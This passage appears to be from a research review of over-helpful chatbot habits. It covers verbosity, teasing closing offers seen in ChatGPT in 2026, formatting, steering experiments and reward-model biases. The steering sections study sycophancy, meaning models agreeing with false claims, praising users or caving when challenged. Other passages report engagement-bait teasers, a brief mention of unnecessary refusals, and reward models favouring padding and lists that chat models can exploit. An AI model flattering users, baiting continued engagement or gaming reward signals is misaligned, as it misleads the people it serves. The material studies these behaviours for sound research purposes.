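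Borisov and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chiang and Lee that gave chat models questions that resembled school arithmetic problems but needed no reasoning, because the answers were already in the text. The models still wrote out long calculations and often introduced errors, so they were less accurate than when they gave short, direct answers. In another study they cite, by Zhang and colleagues in 2025, GPT-4 used more words than necessary in about half of its answers on some tasks, even when told to be concise. The study also found that models wrote more when other signs indicated that they were uncertain. Some excess text may therefore come from uncertainty, which a model could also express by asking a question.

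Heavy structuring is harder to isolate. On the coding prompts, much of the excess is headings, explanations and repeated code blocks. When asked for the Git command that shows a project's state, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it under a heading, then explained the output, printed an example and listed variants. But YapBench ignores Markdown, so a model that put a minimal answer in a needless table could still score well.

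The coding results show that a model can leave out explanations and headings around code and still add unneeded text to other answers. Grok 4 added a median of 2 characters on one-line coding tasks and 248 on factual questions. For Olmo 2 32B, the medians were 21 on coding tasks and 620.5 on vague requests. How much each model adds to short answers therefore varies with the type of request.

### Several behaviours in the same conversations

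Comparisons between separate tests mix differences in habits with differences in prompts and settings. Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026), in *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, avoided this by counting several behaviours in the same conversations. GPT-4.1 played seven people who had just learned that a relative had dementia. The seven had only five personality profiles, because one pair differed only in gender and another only in age. Four models each advised all seven people, and GPT-5.4 counted unhelpful behaviours in the resulting 28 conversations.

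Two of the counted behaviours are close to habits in this report. Failing to close the conversation is a form of failure to stop. Premature problem-solving means proposing solutions before exploring the person's situation, so a model may be giving advice when it should have asked a question. The second and third columns give the average number of instances per conversation, and the last column gives the YapBench average for comparison.

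| | Words per turn | Premature problem-solving | Failures to close | Excess characters in YapBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium | 587 | 4.29 | 0.14 | 361 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 354 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 285 |
| GPT-4.1 | 313 | 1.00 | 0 | 168 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 276 | 0.71 | 0 | 426.2 |

All four models wrote more than the people they were advising, producing between 1.79 and 3.26 words for every word the other person wrote. The apparent link between writing more and proposing solutions sooner depends on Mistral Medium, which wrote the most and was by far the quickest to propose solutions. Among the other three, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the most but was no quicker to propose solutions than DeepSeek V3.2.

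The models rank differently on failure to close, with Claude first, but Claude had only two instances in the whole study and Mistral had one. These counts are too small to establish a ranking, and Fonseca and colleagues found no reliable difference between the models on this measure, though they did find one for premature problem-solving. They also note that a single model did all the counting, so some of the agreement between behaviours could be a halo effect.

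Another count bears on whether models give advice instead of asking questions. The researchers calculated the ratio of reflective remarks to questions in each conversation, which is undefined if the model asks no questions. They could calculate it for all seven conversations with each of the other models, but for only two of the seven with Mistral Medium. Mistral Medium, which wrote and advised most, presumably asked no questions in the other five.

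Of the four models, DeepSeek V3.2 wrote the fewest words per turn to people in distress but had the most excess length in YapBench. The other three rank in the same order in both tests. DeepSeek may shorten its replies when a person is upset, or it may add the most unneeded text when a request has an obvious short answer. Testing it on both kinds of request under the same settings would help distinguish these explanations.

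## What deployed products show

Borisov and colleagues sent their prompts to bare models, but most people use models inside products, where the company adds a system prompt, settings and stored details about the user. These additions can cause behaviour that the model doesn't show without them. They probably did so in ChatGPT in March 2026, when replies began to end with teasing offers to say more.

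### Closing offers in ChatGPT

OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, an update to ChatGPT's most widely used model, on 3 March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking two days later. Users soon complained about how replies ended. TechRadar's *ChatGPT vous bombarde de questions après chaque réponse ?* describes asking what a heart valve replacement involves and getting a good answer with useful pictures. ChatGPT then offered to explain what the operation feels like, how risky it is, what the survival rates are, and which celebrities have had it, adding that there were quite a few. The article reports similar endings after almost every reply.

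The first three are ordinary proactive offers, and a patient awaiting surgery might accept any of them. The fourth leaves out a piece of trivia to make the reader curious.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 16 March announce an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduces "teaser-style phrasing". The examples include "You'll never believe…" and "If you want…", though the second also begins many ordinary offers. The note doesn't mention GPT-5.4 Thinking, but in *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update…* the news aggregator Particle.news cites a report of similar changes to that model. The note also doesn't specify whether OpenAI retrained the model or changed its instructions, whereas OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* in January described a change to GPT-5.2 Instant's personality as a system prompt update.

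Closing offers are older than these models. In May 2025, PatternThrone (2025) reported in *Disable or Customize the "Follow Up" Suggestions*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that they could not find an option to switch off follow-up suggestions on Android. Complaints about teasing seem to be new in March 2026.

### A test without the system prompt

*Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests whether the teasers came from the models themselves. Its author sent GPT-5.x models the question "How can I rake my yard?" 450 times without a system prompt. The question had often produced teasers in ChatGPT, but none of these replies contained one. If the models had produced teasers in even 1% of replies, a run of 450 without one would happen only about 1% of the time.

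The author also collected 864 replies from eight models to random questions from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, again without a system prompt. GPT-5-mini classified three replies as teasers, but the author read and reclassified them, leaving none. This evidence is weak for some models. Claude Opus 4.6 contributed only 33 replies, and a model with teasers in 5% of its replies would produce 33 without one about 18% of the time.

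Ordinary offers were common in the same replies.

| | Replies | Made a proactive offer | Only answered or asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 6.3% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 135 | 6.7% | 87.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 16.4% | 65.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 16.7% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 18.2% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 126 | 19.0% | 78.6% |
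| GPT-5.4 nano | 165 | 57.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 201 | 70.6% | 27.4% |

Teasers therefore seem to have depended on something that ChatGPT added, while ordinary offers did not, so even two forms of one habit can have partly different causes. Removing a line from the system prompt might stop the teasers but leave GPT-5.4 mini offering further help in most of its replies.

In Contreras's study, people rated GPT-5.4 nano lowest of 25 models for giving more information than the user asked for. A model can apparently keep its answers short and still offer more help in over half of them. The two studies used different prompts, so this only suggests that offers and extra content are separable. The LessWrong test can't show whether models that make more offers ask fewer questions, because it counts clarifying questions together with plain answers.

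The post gives two further reasons to think the system prompt was the cause. Several ChatGPT models seemed to start producing teasers at the same time, and to stop at the same time. The author could still get teasers on 16 March but not on 17 March. One change to shared instructions would explain this more easily than simultaneous retraining of several models. But the author inferred the start date from posts on X and calls that part speculative. ChatGPT also differs from a bare model in other ways, such as its memory of past chats, and it may run a slightly different version of the model. A more direct test would add ChatGPT's instructions from early March before the same questions, check that the teasers return, and then remove the instructions one at a time.

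Even if the system prompt was the trigger, training may have made the models receptive to it, as the author acknowledges. If the prompt asked only for replies that keep the conversation moving, a model whose training had rewarded longer conversations might respond with teasers, while another might ask a polite question or ignore the instruction. If the prompt asked for teasers outright, almost any model would have complied, and the episode would be little evidence about training. Researchers could tell these cases apart by giving the same instructions to models from several companies. If only OpenAI's models turned a vague instruction into teasers, the explanation would have to include how OpenAI trained them.

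### Whether offers rose as disclaimers fell

In its announcement *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI promised fewer unnecessary refusals, less moralising before the answer and more direct replies. The Indian Express' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT to cut 'cringe' replies and improve answer quality* adds that the model would use phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." less often. When OpenAI claimed to have cut unneeded text at the start of replies, users were complaining about unneeded text at the end.

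If both accounts are right, one kind of excess increased from one version to the next while the other decreased. That would be evidence against a single disposition and against the Verbosity factor in Contreras's questionnaire, which groups disclaimers with offers of more help.

However, neither change comes with a measured rate. The percentages The Indian Express reports for GPT-5.3 Instant are for factual errors, which OpenAI says fell by 26.8% when the model used the web and 19.7% when it didn't. OpenAI also wanted the model to reach fewer "dead ends", which seems to mean mainly refusals. Training a model to avoid dead ends may also teach it to end replies by inviting the user to continue, but OpenAI has published no test of this.

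Complaints can't fill the gap. The expected number of complaints is roughly

$$C = N \times p \times q,$$

where $N$ is the number of replies people read, $p$ the share of replies with the habit, and $q$ the chance that a reader who meets the habit complains about it. A new wording can raise $q$ while $p$ stays the same. If 30% of replies end in an offer both before and after an update, but the offers change from "Let me know if you'd like more detail" to a hint about unnamed celebrities, complaints could rise tenfold without any increase in offers. Readers who have seen others complain will also look out for the habit, and readers who no longer meet a lecture at the start of a reply may pay more attention to its end. To find out whether offers rose, someone would have had to put the same requests to ChatGPT before and after the update and count.

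### Other changes during 2026

OpenAI's release notes describe several more changes to the five habits during the year, also without rates.

| Date | Product | What OpenAI claims |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Can show a plan at the start, so that the user can redirect it |
| 5 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | Tighter answers, fewer unnecessary follow-up questions, less excess formatting |
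| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer very long or bullet-heavy replies |
| 29 October | GPT-6 for free and Go users | More concise replies, less flattery |

OpenAI says the May release reduces three habits at once. The habits could share a disposition, or OpenAI could have collected the main complaints about the old model and worked on each one. Three weeks later, the company addressed length and lists again but did not mention questions. The first correction may have worked better on questions, or users may have complained about them less.

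OpenAI added visible planning to GPT-5.4 Thinking the same month it reduced teasers, so a company can want more of one of the five behaviours while cutting another.

Products can also place offers of further help outside the reply. In October, OpenAI's coding app Codex began suggesting the user's next message in the message box. These suggestions serve much the same purpose as "Would you like me to…", but a program that counts offers in replies would miss them.

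### What users can switch off

ChatGPT's settings treat some of the habits as separate. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes four controls, which adjust warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* dates them to December 2025. Lowering warmth or enthusiasm should not change a reply's length or completeness, and asking for fewer headers should produce the same kind of advice in paragraphs. None of the four lets users adjust ChatGPT's offers or questions.

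These descriptions show what OpenAI intends, and the sample replies on the page are only illustrations. But a researcher could easily use the controls to test for spillover by turning headers and lists down, sending a few hundred requests and checking whether offers and questions also become rarer.

Turning off the separate switch for follow-up suggestions doesn't seem to stop the model from writing offers. In TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'*, the writer turned it off and still got them, and several users in *Disable or Customize the "Follow Up" Suggestions* reported the same. The switch may control suggestions that the app displays beside the conversation. The TechRadar writer who had asked about heart valves had more success with a custom instruction, which ChatGPT applies to every chat. The writer used it to tell the model not to suggest related topics and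 to end cleanly after the main information. The offers became less frequent but did not disappear, even with a direct instruction against them.

### Written rules

Developers' published rules cover most of the habits, but they don't consistently treat them as one fault or as several. OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec, as reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, lists separate defaults for asking clarifying questions when necessary, helping without overstepping, and being thorough but efficient. But it also describes the planned "interactive" setting, which would have changed formatting, chattiness and questions together. In *Shaping your agent's personality*, OpenAI also groups habits together, telling developers that describing a personality in the system prompt helps control verbosity, structure and how an agent makes decisions.

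OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including care and faithfulness to human intent. The new version retires most detailed style guidance, according to the company's note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. OpenAI's reason, as reported in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), is that the form of a reply should suit each user's language, culture and preferences. Under this version, a tester would need to know something about the reader before calling a table excessive.

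The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec still gives guidance on questions, offers and scope. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, which compares the old and new texts, the model should ask for clarification when needed and try to cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous request. It should also check with users who might regret a request on reflection, or who might want an opportunity they haven't noticed. Users can now explicitly override the rule on controlling side effects, which limits what an agent changes while doing a task.

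These rules can increase one habit while reducing another. Covering every meaning of a vague request makes the answer longer, while asking what the user meant adds a question but avoids the extra text. Asking whether the user wants to pursue a new opportunity is itself a proactive offer, so a model could follow the guidance faithfully and still make more offers than its users like.

Two examples show when OpenAI wants a model to ask the user a question before acting. In one, a user asks for chicken pad thai, and an old order confirmation mentions a severe peanut allergy. In the approved reply, the model finds a restaurant but, before ordering, asks about adding an allergy note. In the other, which Infobae describes, a user wants to compare job offers. The model may apply a preference the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and easy to correct.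 The user can fix a mistaken assumption about the jobs with one more message, but a mistake about the allergy could be dangerous. thezvi finds the pad thai example odd, since people with severe peanut allergies seldom order the dish, and objects that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to guide a model in hard cases.

Anthropic also combines general and specific guidance. thezvi contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the principles for its Claude models. But the system prompt for Claude Opus 5 has separate instructions on brevity, lists, questions and letting the user leave.

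Like separate sentences in a system prompt, separate rules are weak evidence of separate causes. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the Spec deliberately contains several kinds of guidance because different parts of a model's behaviour need different handling. That is a reason to write separate rules whether or not the behaviours share a cause. A single rule would not prove a single cause either. OpenAI's regrouping of its guidance under five values did not change how habits were connected in its existing models. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to OpenAI, current models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

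Scores for how well models follow each rule would be more informative, and OpenAI has begun to collect them. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that test 225 clauses of the Model Spec as it stood in March. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counts as compliance. GPT-5.3 Instant complied on 84% of the prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%, in the same month that users were complaining about both models' closing offers. An overall score can hide frequent failures on one rule. The test also averages fewer than three prompts per clause, which is too few to show whether models that break the rule on questions tend to break the rules on length or formatting.

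## Experiments on the model's internal representations

Steering experiments can test whether the five habits share an internal cause, which can't be determined from a company's release notes or published rules. The most careful of these experiments study sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user too much. Researchers could use the same method to study over-helpful behaviour, but the sycophancy results are only an analogy for it.

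### Finding a direction and adding it

Suppose a researcher wants to find the direction for proactive offers. She collects replies with an offer and replies without one, records the activations $h$ at the same layer and position in each, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{with offer}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without offer}}.$$

To steer the model, she adds a multiple of this difference in means while the model writes:

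$$h' = h + \alpha w.$$

If the direction works, adding it to the model's activations with a positive $\alpha$ produces more offers of help, and a negative $\alpha$ produces fewer. The experiment requires access to the model's internals, so outside researchers mostly study openly released models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

She can then find a direction for headings and compare the two using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the cosine is .8, moving the activations one unit along the direction for offers also moves them .8 of a unit along the direction for headings, so headings should become more common too. If the cosine is 0, headings should not become more common. But later layers can combine directions that are at right angles, so she also has to steer along one direction and count how often the other habits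 appear.

The result depends on the example replies. If the replies with offers are also longer, $w$ will contain a component for length, so the two sets of replies should have the same average length.

### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for separate directions for agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a correct claim, and praising the user. They used nine sets of simple questions, one on arithmetic and eight on facts. In one example, the user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, and a sycophantic model agrees. They kept only questions the model could answer correctly on its own, so that a wrong answer would not merely reflect an inability to answer. They also varied praise independently of whether the claim was true.

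In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the main model tested, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about .99. The cosine fell to about .07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The direction for praise had a cosine below .2 with both at every layer. The pattern was similar in four other models.

The steering results also suggest that the behaviours are separate. Each cell gives the change in the steered behaviour, followed by the largest change in either of the other two, in percentage points averaged over layers.

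| Steered behaviour | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with false claims | 16.6 / 1.0 | 10.4 / 1.5 | 7.1 / 0.6 |
| Agreement with correct claims | 8.7 / 0.4 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 7.6 / 2.2 |
| Praise | 9.3 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 0.0 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

The steering results are weaker evidence for two kinds of agreement than they look. Before steering, the model agreed with every correct claim and almost no false ones. If both kinds of agreement came from a single readiness to agree, increasing it would raise agreement only with false claims, because agreement with correct claims was already at its maximum. Decreasing it would mainly lower agreement with correct claims, since there was little agreement with false ones to lose. The researchers steered in exactly these directions, so a single readiness to agree could have produced the same results.

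The small cosine has another possible explanation too. Suppose the activations contain a component $A$ for agreeing and a component $C$, at right angles to it, for the claim being true. In a balanced set of examples, the direction for agreeing with false claims is then proportional to $A - C$ and the direction for agreeing with correct ones to $A + C$. Their cosine is

$$\frac{|A|^2 - |C|^2}{|A|^2 + |C|^2},$$

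which is .07 when $C$ is about 93% as long as $A$. The two directions would be nearly at right angles even though both contain the same component for agreeing.

A harder test, using questions about common misconceptions, avoids some of these problems. Before any steering, 49.8% of the model's replies agreed with misinformation. Steering along the direction for agreeing with false claims changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as it changed the other behaviours. The corresponding ratio for agreement with correct claims was 2.9.

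Praise is more clearly separate. In the two Qwen models, steering towards either praise or agreement with false claims had little effect on the other. Offers and headings are visibly different behaviours, as praise and agreement are, so praise and agreement are the closer analogy for the five habits. In Llama, however, steering towards praise changed another behaviour by a fifth as much as it changed praise, so the separation is not complete.

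### Factual and opinion sycophancy

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) further divides sycophantic agreement into factual and opinion sycophancy. In the test conversations, the user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, and the assistant corrects the claim or takes a neutral position. The user then objects with a phrase such as "That's plain wrong." Giving in on the false claim counts as factual sycophancy, and giving in on the opinion counts as opinion sycophancy. The researchers found a direction for each kind, steered the model with it, and measured how much both kinds changed.

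| | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two directions | .84 | −.11 |
| Change in factual sycophancy, using its own direction | 68 points | 22 points |
| Change in factual sycophancy, using the opinion direction | 64 points | 11 points |
| Change in opinion sycophancy, using its own direction | 80 points | 59 points |
| Change in opinion sycophancy, using the factual direction | 82 points | 19 points |

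The two directions are almost interchangeable in Gemma but largely separate in Llama. The five habits could likewise share a cause in one company's model and not in another's. The angle between two directions is not enough to show whether the behaviours are independent. Llama's two directions are close to right angles, yet steering with one still changed the other kind of sycophancy by 11 or 19 points.

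Baez and colleagues checked these results with two other methods. They first trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's activations to predict whether a reply is sycophantic. On an accuracy scale where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Llama's factual probe scored .91 on factual conversations but only .61 on opinion ones, while Gemma's fell only from .98 to .91. The second method was linear discriminant analysis, which finds the axis that best separates two groups relative to the variation within them. Plots along this axis again showed more overlap between factual and opinion sycophancy in Gemma than in Llama.

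Part of the similarity in Gemma may come from wording. A classifier that used only the text of the replies scored .97 on factual conversations and .91 on opinion ones, almost as high as the probes. In the paper's examples, Gemma gives in with much the same apologetic phrases in both kinds of conversation.

Another probe distinguished factual conversations from opinion conversations almost perfectly in both models, including Gemma. So a probe that distinguishes replies with offers from replies with headings would not show that the two habits have separate causes, because it might only detect a difference in the replies' content.

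Separate directions also reduced Llama's sycophancy more than one combined direction did. The combined direction could reduce factual sycophancy to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14% before too many of the steered replies became unclear. Two directions with separately adjusted strengths reduced them to 9% and 7%. But Baez and colleagues steered each model at only one layer. In Vennemeyer and colleagues' study, the cosine between two directions ranged from .99 to .07 depending on the layer, so steering at another layer might have given different results.

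### How one direction can cover several habits

Other researchers had already steered sycophancy as a single trait. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues prompted a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and took the difference between the two sets of activations. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that they found directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and that adding a direction strengthened the trait while subtracting it weakened the trait. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a written description of the trait.

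A researcher could therefore describe an over-helpful assistant and obtain one direction for it, even if the five habits were unrelated inside the model. Suppose the habits have directions of equal length, all at right angles to one another. Their average has a cosine of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{5}} \approx .45$$

with each of them, so steering along the average would change all five. Steering along the direction for offers alone would leave the other four unchanged. Vennemeyer and colleagues give a similar explanation of why earlier studies could steer sycophancy as one trait.

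The habits might instead share a component. If each habit's direction is the sum of a shared component and an equally long component of its own, any two directions have a cosine of .5. Steering along the average would again change all five habits, and steering along one habit's own component would change only that habit. Both explanations are therefore compatible with finding a broad direction that works and with finding a narrow one. To tell the explanations apart, the researcher has to compare the habits' directions with one another and measure the side effects of steering along each.

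Vennemeyer and colleagues took each behaviour's direction, removed the components it shared with the other two behaviours, and could still steer the model with what was left. This shows that each behaviour has a component of its own, but the behaviours may still have something in common.

The behaviours a broad direction covers also depend on the replies used to compute it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used a language model to label the kinds of sycophancy in the replies used to compute a single sycophancy vector. The replies contained several kinds, but emotional validation was rare. Similarly, an over-helpfulness direction computed mostly from long replies with headings might have little to do with clarifying questions.

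### The Assistant Axis

The best-known broad direction separates a model's usual assistant character from other characters. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester or a ghost. Each model produced 1,200 replies per role, and the researchers averaged the activations from those that adopted the role. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the averages differ most.

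The main component ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. It was very similar in all three models, with correlations above .92. The Assistant Axis is the average for the default assistant minus the average for the roles. Steering away from the assistant end made models more likely to claim another identity. Steering towards it made them less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a harmful character.

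Lu and colleagues did not measure how steering along the axis affected plans, questions, offers, headings or failure to stop. The axis is also not an obvious place to look for differences in these habits, because it separates an assistant from characters such as a pirate, and a model that makes too many offers and one that makes none are both assistants. The default assistant sat almost at the extreme of the main component but near the middle of the others, so differences between ordinary assistant replies may appear mainly on the other components.

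The researchers also repeated the analysis with 240 traits, which are closer to the habits than roles are. In Gemma, "methodical" and "structuralist" were at one end of the main component. The next component had "concise" and "closure-seeking" at one end and "proactive" and "exploratory" at the other. This fits the idea that proactive offers, length and failure to stop go together, while heavy structuring is separate. But these traits were not among the most extreme on the second component in Qwen or Llama. Principal component analysis, like varimax, also keeps its components at right angles whether or not the underlying tendencies are independent. Finally, the activations came from replies in which the model was told to show or avoid each trait, so they may reflect how a model acts out the word "proactive" more than how it behaves by default.

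### Steering between the assistant and the user

*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports effects that resemble three of the five habits, though in models playing the user. Developers test assistants with such models, which tend to be too cooperative and wordy to pass for real users. The researchers had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on 720 real conversations, once as the user and once as the assistant. They subtracted the average activations for the assistant reflections from the average for the user reflections, then steered along the resulting vector in several tests.

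| Test | Measure | No steering | Strongest steering towards the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a request | Brevity, from 1 to 5 | 1.66 | 3.52 |
| Predict whether a user will leave | Conversations predicted to end early | 48.4% | 66.8% |
| Play a confused maths student | Messages with a clarification question | 75.1% | 73.2% |

Steering towards the assistant lowered the brevity score to 1.01. In one example, a request for help with flat-pack furniture became a sequence of instructions, from laying out the parts to tightening the fasteners. The same direction therefore affected length, stopping and, in this example, something like planning, but hardly affected questions.

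This does not apply directly to assistants' replies, because a student's question about a maths problem differs from an assistant's question about what the user wants, and the model was predicting when a user would leave rather than deciding when to end its own work. Steering also made the model more likely to end a conversation but not much better at judging when to do so. It identified the right moment in at most 5.9% of cases. A similar change in an assistant could make it stop too soon instead of failing to stop.

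Jeong and colleagues also found directions for 20 traits they associate with assistants, including being structured, complete and wordy. They compared each of these directions with the user direction, and most pointed slightly away from it. They did not steer along the trait directions. Pointing away from the same direction is weak evidence that two traits are related. For example, if "structured" and "wordy" each had a cosine of −.2 with the user direction, their cosine with each other could be anywhere from −.92 to 1.

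### Side effects across many behaviours

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) gives the most direct evidence that steering can change several over-helpful behaviours together. The study covers 67 behaviours in three models. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs were significantly linked, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. In Gemma 3 4B, steering the model's initiative changed 36 other behaviours.

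The largest pattern in these side effects was a trade-off between elaboration and terseness. Initiative, depth of explanation and "scaffolding" (presumably step-by-step support for the user) rose together as concise replies became less common. Initiative is close to proactive offers, while depth and scaffolding probably overlap with heavy structuring and failure to stop. Reply length accounted for at most 19% of the links.

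In replies without steering, however, the largest pattern explained only 8.6% to 10.0% of the variation, or about as much as six of the 67 behaviours account for if all count equally. The paper argues from this result that the links come from steering, not from how the behaviours were scored. Behaviours that change together under steering may therefore be only loosely connected in ordinary replies. The side effects are still a practical problem for a developer who wants to correct one habit by steering, whether or not the habits normally share a cause.

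Some side effects of steering may simply be damage. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered replies scored 44.0 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompting methods, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. A model that can no longer write a coherent answer may also make fewer offers and ask fewer questions. Researchers can check for this by adding a random direction of the same length and seeing whether offers and questions drop just as much.

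The same paper found that steering works fairly well for general dispositions but poorly for precise formatting. So if steering against needless questions leaves headings unchanged, the two habits may be separate, or headings may be hard to steer. To tell which, the researcher first has to show that steering along some direction can change how often the model uses headings.

Side effects can also depend on the steering method. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested three ways of steering a Qwen model towards honesty and compassion. Stronger steering made replies modestly longer with two of the methods but not with the third. Other researchers use steering to shorten the reasoning that models write before they answer, as *VERS* (2026) describes. Counting headings, offers and questions in the final replies would be a simple way to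 test whether steering against excessive planning also affects the other habits.

### Whether the model normally uses the direction

If adding a direction to the model's activations produces more offers, the direction can cause offers, but the model might still make most of its ordinary offers in some other way. Strong steering can also push activations well outside their usual range. If ordinary replies vary by about one unit along the direction and the researcher adds eight, the result may be weak evidence about why some ordinary replies contain offers and others do not.

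Jeong and colleagues tested whether activation along the direction predicts the behaviour without steering. Across 3,150 simulated conversations, the more the activations resembled the user role, the more the simulated user behaved like a real one, with a correlation of .43, or .31 after controlling for length. This correlation does not establish that the direction causes the behaviour in unsteered conversations.

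A direction that predicts a behaviour may also fail to control it. Baez and colleagues cite a study by Genadi and colleagues in which a probe could detect sycophancy from activations, but steering with the probe's direction had limited effect.

The researcher can also remove the direction and see whether the behaviour disappears. Vennemeyer and colleagues removed the directions for one behaviour and could then no longer detect it in the activations, but in later layers they could still detect the other two behaviours. They did not report whether removing the directions for praise stopped a model from praising users.

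Lu and colleagues' method of activation capping could provide a gentler test of the five habits. Instead of adding a fixed amount everywhere, they changed activations only when these fell below a minimum along the Assistant Axis. This reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% with no overall loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. For a direction $u$ of length 1 that increases offers, a researcher would set a maximum $\tau$ instead:

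$$h' = h - u\,\max(h \cdot u - \tau,\; 0).$$

The cap would leave activations below $\tau$ unchanged. The researcher could choose $\tau$ from replies in which an offer was useful, apply the cap to requests that need no offer, and count instances of all five habits. If needless questions and headings also became rarer while the rest of each reply kept its usual length, the result would support a shared cause much more strongly than when a strong push changes everything at once.

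## What preference data and reward models favour

Researchers use steering to look for a shared cause inside a finished model. They can also look for one in training by examining the comparisons of replies that developers use in preference training, and the reward models built from those comparisons. One possible cause is that raters reward anything that looks like effort. There is good evidence on length and structure, less on questions and offers, and almost none on planning.

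### How a list earns reward of its own

To train a reward model on raters' choices, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that reply A beats reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

When a reward model scores two responses equally, each has a predicted 50% chance of being the one a rater prefers. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

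Suppose 100 pairs each contain one reply with a list and one in plain prose. The raters care only about accuracy and always choose the more accurate reply. In 70 pairs that is the one with the list, perhaps because the more careful models also like lists. A reward model that can detect lists but can't judge accuracy will fit these choices best by giving a list a score of

$$\ln\frac{70}{30} \approx .85.$$

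A reward model with some ability to judge accuracy still rewards lists. Suppose it identifies the more accurate reply 80% of the time, whichever reply has the list. It will then give about 1.39 points to the reply it judges more accurate and still give .85 for a list, because the list is a useful clue when that judgement may be wrong. A chat model trained on these scores can gain .85 by adding a list to any answer, even though no rater wanted one.

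Because the formula uses subtraction, anything both replies share also cancels out. If both end with an offer, the rater's choice contains no information about offers. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. If a model already ends nearly every reply with an offer, and its developers compare only that model's replies, preference training may barely change this habit.

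### Changing one feature at a time

Work on these biases began with length. Singhal and colleagues reported in 2024 that length correlated with raters' choices and with reward models' scores, and others found similar preferences for lists, bold text and emojis. But longer replies often contain more information, so a correlation can't show whether raters or reward models favour length itself.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to isolate five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to increase the feature, then rewrote the result to reduce it again. Each pair consisted of the two rewritten versions, so any side effects of rewriting should be present in both. Three people judged each pair. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves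 because these needed expert knowledge.

Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of comparisons, chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. The models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. They chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also counted how often a model's choice differed from that of most human judges. On jargon and vagueness, they differed in more than half of the pairs, about as often as if the model had chosen at random. On structure, they differed in only 12.6%, but this mostly reflects a shared preference for structure. If the reward models and the people had each picked the structured version at random 89.5% of the time, they would still have disagreed on only 19% of pairs.

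Developers also use chat models to compare replies, and these models have their own biases. Three chat models chose the more sycophantic version of a reply roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

People liked structure but disliked padding, which is hard to reconcile with a general taste for apparent effort. However, GPT-4o had been told to make the answer longer and change nothing else, so the extra words should have added no information. Raters may still prefer longer replies that contain more information.

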